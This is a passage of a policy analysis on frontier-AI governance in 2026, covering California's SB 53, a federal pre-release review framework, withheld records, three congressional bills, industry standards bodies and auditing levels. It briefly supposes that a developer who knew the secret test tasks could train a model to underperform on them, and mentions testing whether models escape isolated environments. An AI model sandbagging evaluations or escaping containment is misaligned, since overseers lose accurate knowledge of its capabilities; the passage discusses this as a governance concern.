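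Little public evidence exists yet on how the published frameworks use standards. SB 53 would let OpenAI and Anthropic keep their different baselines for biological uplift. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, claims that developers' own risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important incidents. This is one observer's judgement in a short blog post, but the law makes it hard to check by exempting incident reports and developers' summaries of internal-use risks from California's public records law. The state's first anonymised report on incidents is not due until January 2027.

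California has since passed two laws on auditing, which Moses summarises. Neither requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with criteria for approval due by May 2027. If someone sues an audited company, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" its liability. This is weaker than the EU's presumption of conformity, because a court can decide how much weight to give the audit. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and sets independence and reporting standards for them.

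In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend by 16 November whether independent verification should be mandatory. California law currently sets no safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

### The executive order of 2 June

The federal framework began with Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave agencies 60 days to set up the following procedure:

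1. Agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
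4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, an earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some in the industry wanted 14. The signed version added the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, to those consulted, but the NSA makes the decision.

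Law firms immediately questioned how voluntary the procedure would be. Ropes & Gray (2026) called it voluntary in form but noted that it created classified benchmarks and a period of government review before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or extract concessions. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon gave other developers a reason to cooperate, regardless of what the order said about licences.

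On 2 July, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was negotiating release standards with AI companies. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and specify who could use new models in the United States and abroad. An announcement was possible within a week, but the framework took another month. On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finished it.

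The order was therefore in force during the Fable 5 dispute, but the framework was not ready. Even a finished threshold might not have helped much, because the order concerns how capable a model is before release, not how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify withdrawing a model already on sale.

### The withheld documents

The White House did not publish the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested it on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, on the group's website. In September the government released 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), a critic of the secrecy who received a copy of the records from the group, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

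Protect Democracy narrowed its request that month to the framework itself, the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the identities of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the arrangements. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

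Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the index of withheld records lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. To withhold it, the government cited Exemption 1 (information classified for national security), Exemption 3 (information that another law keeps secret) and Exemption 5 (privileged material such as internal deliberations and legal advice). The office added that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release.

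There are good security reasons to keep some of this secret. A test of hacking ability may reveal which techniques the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps which ones it uses. A hostile government could train its own models on the tasks. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them to avoid being covered.

These reasons are weaker for the rest of the framework. Exam boards keep upcoming questions secret but publish the syllabus and the rules for appeals. The order already discloses who decides and how long the government may have access. Knowing what evidence a developer receives with a decision, or how the developer can object, seems unlikely to help an attacker. The government may have a legal right to withhold such details, but it has not publicly explained why security requires withholding them.

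### Who can use a secret standard

The NSA and a developer that has seen the criteria can use them as a common reference. They can run the same tests, compare the results with the same threshold and argue about a particular score. This may be enough to decide which models need early attention from defenders.

But it's unclear how much developers see, because the order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". That could mean a full set of results or a single sentence. A developer that learns only that its model is covered cannot predict the decision on its next model or show that the NSA made a mistake. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

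A start-up that has not yet dealt with the government cannot plan around a threshold it has not seen. Customers and foreign regulators cannot tell what it means for a model to have been tested and cleared, or whether officials treated two competing developers alike. Equal treatment matters when the government helps decide who gets a model first.

The secrecy of the federal criteria also limits California's ability to enforce SB 53. A developer might reasonably treat the federal framework as a national standard and write in its SB 53 framework that it complies. SB 53 lets the developer redact details to protect national security, as long as it describes the kind of redaction and the reason for it where it safely can. The Attorney General would struggle to prove a claim of compliance false without access to the classified criteria.

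Publishing the general threshold would solve part of this. For example, the government could state that a model is covered if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without expert help, but keep the systems and tasks used in the test secret. Outsiders could not repeat the test, but they would know what kind of ability it was meant to detect.

### CAISI's loss of independence

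CAISI would be the obvious body to explain such results to the public, because it published detailed assessments of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 earlier in the year. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that members of Congress began asking in August why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. NIST has continued to publish guidance on how to run tests, including its November draft on uplift, but outsiders cannot read what the government's own tests have found.

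The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now also runs the centre.

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and no published document sets out the arrangement.

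Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry or its own politics. Supporters reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It could also make coordination easier, since the June order gives roles to the NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security.

There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but a change would probably go unnoticed because the centre no longer publishes its assessments. A testing body is most useful when it can reach an inconvenient conclusion. CAISI apparently did so in June about Fable 5's safeguards, but the public learned of that conclusion only because Anthropic chose to repeat it.

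The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards. In September Trump instead asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, without explaining how anyone would monitor it. The White House has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Unless the government also publishes audit criteria, auditors may apply different criteria to each developer.

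### Three bills in Congress

Pressure for public federal standards grew during the autumn. In September a coalition organised around ARI (2026) and groups such as Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration in October to set safety standards and to test more rigorously whether models can escape from isolated test environments.

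By early December, Congress had three main proposals, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison below is based on Hashim and colleagues.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | What the regulator would define |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | A system of evaluations, but no binding safety standards |
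| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | What a model needs for approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and levels of human oversight |

The FRONTIER Act would be the easiest to start, because the regulator wouldn't have to agree on safety standards first. But a power to block dangerous models needs some definition of "dangerous". Without a binding standard, the regulator might have to decide case by case, and a developer could object, as Anthropic did in June, that it couldn't have known the rule beforehand.

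MONITOR would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, even though the June order stated that it created no licensing requirement. A statute could at least require the government to publish its criteria and give companies a right of appeal.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest towards a common reference, since government evaluators would test every developer's models against government standards. It would cover models that companies use only internally, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. But most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, by which time the models in use would be several generations newer. The regulator would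 also have to define a "rate of growth in capabilities", although evaluators still disagree about how to express a single model's ability as one number. A centre with CAISI's present budget could hardly do this work.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would have suspended state rules for three years. The version Obernolte introduced in July was intended to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state regulations, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill.

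A single national rule would give developers one set of definitions, but it could also replace a strong state law with a weaker federal one. ARI's coalition therefore asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Under that approach, however, California might classify a model as a frontier model when the federal government does not. SB 53 already reduces this risk. When California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must align them with any federal definition that is consistent with the law's purposes. The state can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

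## Standards written by or with AI companies

Leading AI companies published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them to. These documents are the main source material for any standard on frontier AI. In 2026, three groups set out to write common rules, and AI companies or their trade body support all three.

### What the companies' frameworks share

METR proposed frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by March 2025 and looks for nine elements in each.

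All twelve companies explained how they would update their policies. Eleven covered the security of model weights, and eleven covered safeguards on released models. Only eight set conditions for halting a release, and seven for halting development. Seven promised to bring out a model's full abilities during tests, without which a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

METR drew up its list in 2024 from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so these three have all nine elements. Microsoft and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, also have all nine, while Cohere and Nvidia have three each. The count therefore shows how closely a company follows the first three, but is only weak evidence of how safe its models are. Companies can also interpret the same element differently. xAI's draft proposed benchmark scores as thresholds, while Microsoft chose qualitative descriptions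 because it considered them more flexible.

The comparison is dated, since Anthropic later dropped its implied promise to pause. But the differences matter more than they did in 2025, because new laws increasingly treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account, a trend that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) observes.

### What older risk standards would add

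Other industries have used standards to manage dangerous products for decades. ISO 31000 covers risk management in any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 applies it to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares these standards with the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It does not examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail, because risk management is only one part of that standard.

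| Subject | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Top management is accountable, and a separate body oversees it | A named officer or group decides, and only some mention oversight |
| Resources | The organisation must provide enough staff and money | Mostly vague or silent |
| Thresholds | The organisation justifies its criteria | The reasons often remain unstated |
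| Size of a risk | Severity combined with likelihood | The link from test results to severity and likelihood is often missing |
| Outside testing | Rarely mentioned | Common, but companies differ on when and how much |
| Serious incidents | The general standards do not explicitly cover reporting | Some companies set up reporting channels |

The most important gap is probably that capability thresholds are not linked to the likelihood of harm. Suppose two developers each find that a model could help a beginner make a known weapon. One sells the model to twenty vetted laboratories, and the other offers it free to 100 million people. Both models cross the same capability threshold, but someone is far more likely to misuse the second. A developer following ISO 31000 would have to consider both severity and likelihood, then judge how much risk remains after its safeguards.

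But ISO 31000 would not give either developer a method for estimating that likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues find the older standards abstract and slow to change, and they want future standards to combine the structure of the older ones with the thresholds and tests in the companies' frameworks. They also recommend that a developer state in advance which decisions a test result can lead to, such as releasing the model, strengthening its safeguards or stopping development.

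### Three efforts of 2026

In 2025, Roberts and Ziosi found considerable ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it, and who should do it. The three groups have answered these questions differently.

| | INCITS project | Appia Foundation | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | An accredited American standards committee | A non-profit project of the Linux Foundation | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic |
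| Who can take part | Industry, government, academia and civil society | Organisations that join as members | Undecided |
| Output | A framework for managing frontier risks | Criteria for assessing AI systems against existing standards | Voluntary standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Legal powers | None | None | None reported |
| Latest known status | Open call for participants, June 2026 | Drafting specifications since its launch in June 2026 | Launch planned for late 2026 or early 2027 |

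The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which must therefore balance different interests, answer objections and hear appeals. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced a standards project, INCITS 594202x, on 16 June. The project is meant to cover the whole process of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose models, including the creation of cyber or biological threats.

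The project comes closest to what Ziosi and colleagues recommended, and to the formal ISO and IEC definition of a standard. Industry still has a strong position. Chris Meserole, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and was due to moderate a session on it in July, with speakers from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. By early December, INCITS did not appear to have published a draft or a list of participants, so outsiders could not yet judge how balanced the group was.

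### From a standard to a checklist

The Linux Foundation (2026) launched the Appia Foundation on 17 June to write details that ISO standards may leave out. For example, an ISO standard may require a company to manage bias in its software without specifying what evidence an assessor should ask for. Appia's work has two layers, one containing requirements and guidance and the other covering how to evaluate whether a system meets them.

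The Appia Foundation's thirteen founding members include model and platform companies (Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), industrial firms such as Siemens and Ericsson, the certification company Nemko and the insurer Armilla AI. Anthropic was not a founding member. According to Nemko Digital, the specifications are written in working groups open to all members. The foundation plans an advisory board for academics, governments and civil society, but this would give them less influence than the members who draft the specifications. Some members also stand to profit from the specifications, since Nemko sells assessments and Armilla sells insurance.

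Appia's most useful idea is "evidence pass-through". Suppose a bank builds a loan assistant on another company's model. The model's developer shows once that it protects its weights and tests for jailbreaks, and every customer can rely on that evidence. The bank then only has to show that its own part works, for instance that the assistant treats applicants fairly.

Reusing evidence from earlier assessments could save much repeated work, and OpenAI hopes it will help institutions in different countries trust each other's assessments. But the evidence has to fit the new use. If a bank connects a model to its customers' accounts, a jailbreak test on the plain chatbot no longer covers the worst that could happen. A specification would have to state which changes in a model's use or version invalidate earlier evidence.

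Appia describes conformity with its specifications as a technical result and leaves regulators to decide whether conformity satisfies the law. Its steering committee has not decided whether Appia will develop its own certification schemes. The specifications will be free to read, although some will refer to ISO documents that readers may have to buy.

### The authority planned by three developers

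On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, proposed an American body that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. Representatives of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began to meet regularly that month. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

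Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays that this plan stalled when a draft White House order did not win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without the government.

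Most details about the standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic come from unnamed people familiar with the talks. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026), a Chinese summary, lists the planned tasks: voluntary safety and security standards, support for outside testing before release, rules for reporting incidents, and qualifications for independent auditors. The companies had not decided whether the body would test models itself, who could join, or how it would divide work with regulators. Sina's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

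The authority would also decide which models count as "frontier" and so fall under its standards. California and the federal government already define such models differently, so a third definition would help only if the authority explained how it relates to the other two.

### What FINRA has and the plan lacks

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for Wall Street, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. Its power comes from federal law, which requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join.

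If a brokerage firm misleads its customers, FINRA's examiners can demand its records, and a disciplinary panel can fine, suspend or expel it. Expulsion effectively ends the firm's business with the public. The firm can appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees FINRA, and then to a court. The SEC also has to approve most of FINRA's rules before they take effect.

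| Feature | FINRA | Planned authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal with the public | Undecided, with voluntary standards |
| Rules | Written by FINRA, mostly subject to SEC approval | Written by the authority, with no government approval |
| Discipline | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Enforcement powers not set out |
| Supervision | SEC | No government oversight |
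| Appeals | To the SEC, then the courts | None reported |

The proposed body resembles FINRA mainly in its funding and private status. Hassabis expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need skilled staff and a lot of computing power. An AI company that disliked a ruling could presumably leave and keep selling its models, unless its customers or insurers required membership.

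The founders could not supply the missing features alone. They can promise to obey an arbitrator, but they can't make Meta or a Chinese developer join. Even FINRA's powers depend on public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped it from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body probably may not use that power without supervision. If Congress wanted a body like FINRA for AI, it would have to pass a law and choose an agency to supervise that body.

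### Who would check the companies

Someone needs to confirm a company's claim that it meets a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors verify developers' claims about safety and security, using secure access to non-public information. They grade these audits by how much confidence the findings deserve, from AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) to AAL-4.

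- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can speak mainly about one system. This is the best of current practice, and the paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and look at the company more broadly. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- At AAL-3, they take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
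- At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels. Higher levels require deeper access, which may include the model's internals, the training process, records of the company's computing use, minutes of its decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few of the auditors might read certain files on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

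To check a developer's claim that it published every safety test it ran on a model, an AAL-1 auditor might compare the published report with a list from the company. An AAL-2 auditor could also read test logs and question the staff who ran the tests. To rule out a hidden test, an AAL-4 auditor might have to account for all the computing power the company used, which shows why the highest level is not yet achievable.

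An assurance level describes the quality of the check and doesn't measure how demanding the standard is. If auditors at AAL-2 measure a company only against its own framework, they can confirm that it kept its promises, even if those promises were weak. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own measures and to consider regulations and industry best practice too. They also want findings to expire automatically when the model or its surroundings change too much.

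### When the audited company pays

An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to please them. If an auditor earns $10 million a year, $4 million of it from one developer, a harsh report on that developer could cost it 40% of its income, while a lenient one might cost it nothing for years.

American accounting shows the risk of letting an industry regulate itself. Auditors largely did so until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors under the SEC's supervision.

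Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would have its standards approved by government and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test or audit AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits, although stricter rules on independence would also bind those organisations.

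Under the September plan, the three developers would create the body that decides who is qualified to audit them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises the question of who chooses the watchdogs in its headline. The question is urgent because the White House has set a deadline of 31 December for hiring outside auditors, and developers may choose theirs before anyone has set qualifications. Developers could pay into a common fund and have someone else assign the auditors and pay them from it, but this would help little if the same developers controlled the fund.

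### Whether companies should write the rules

Companies know the most about their own models and can act quickly. Meserole argues that the INCITS standard will keep risk management in step with the technology. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have the expertise, capacity and agility to ensure high standards. Even Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a critic of self-regulation, accepts in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that the companies' technical knowledge should inform federal rules.

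ARI objects that "those who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them". It says developers have weakened their safety commitments over the past year, which is partly why it wants binding government standards. Stan reports that Bill Gates has also called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez supports guardrails but objects to his largest rivals writing them. He has a commercial interest in objecting, but METR's comparison partly supports him. The three companies behind the planned authority have all nine of METR's elements and Cohere has three, so a standard based on those three companies' practices would require far more change from Cohere than from them.

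Costs could have the same effect. If a full audit cost $5 million, it would equal 0.05% of revenue for a developer earning $10 billion and 5% for one earning $100 million. The authority could reduce the burden by exempting less capable models or by charging members according to their size, but neither would give smaller companies a vote on the rules.

Experience in other industries gives some support to both sides. FINRA can draw on industry knowledge and money and still punish its members. But in 2009 a special committee of its own board found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate the frauds of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud despite repeated warnings, so federal supervision does not guarantee that fraud will be caught. Voluntary rules have a weaker record, as the American electricity industry found when its reliability standards were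 voluntary.

Companies' knowledge is therefore a good reason to let them draft a standard, but not to let them approve it or judge their own compliance. Of the three efforts, only the INCITS project's rules require drafters to answer outsiders' objections. Answering objections takes time, and the companies' authority could well publish first. Regulators and customers might then adopt its definitions because nothing else is ready.
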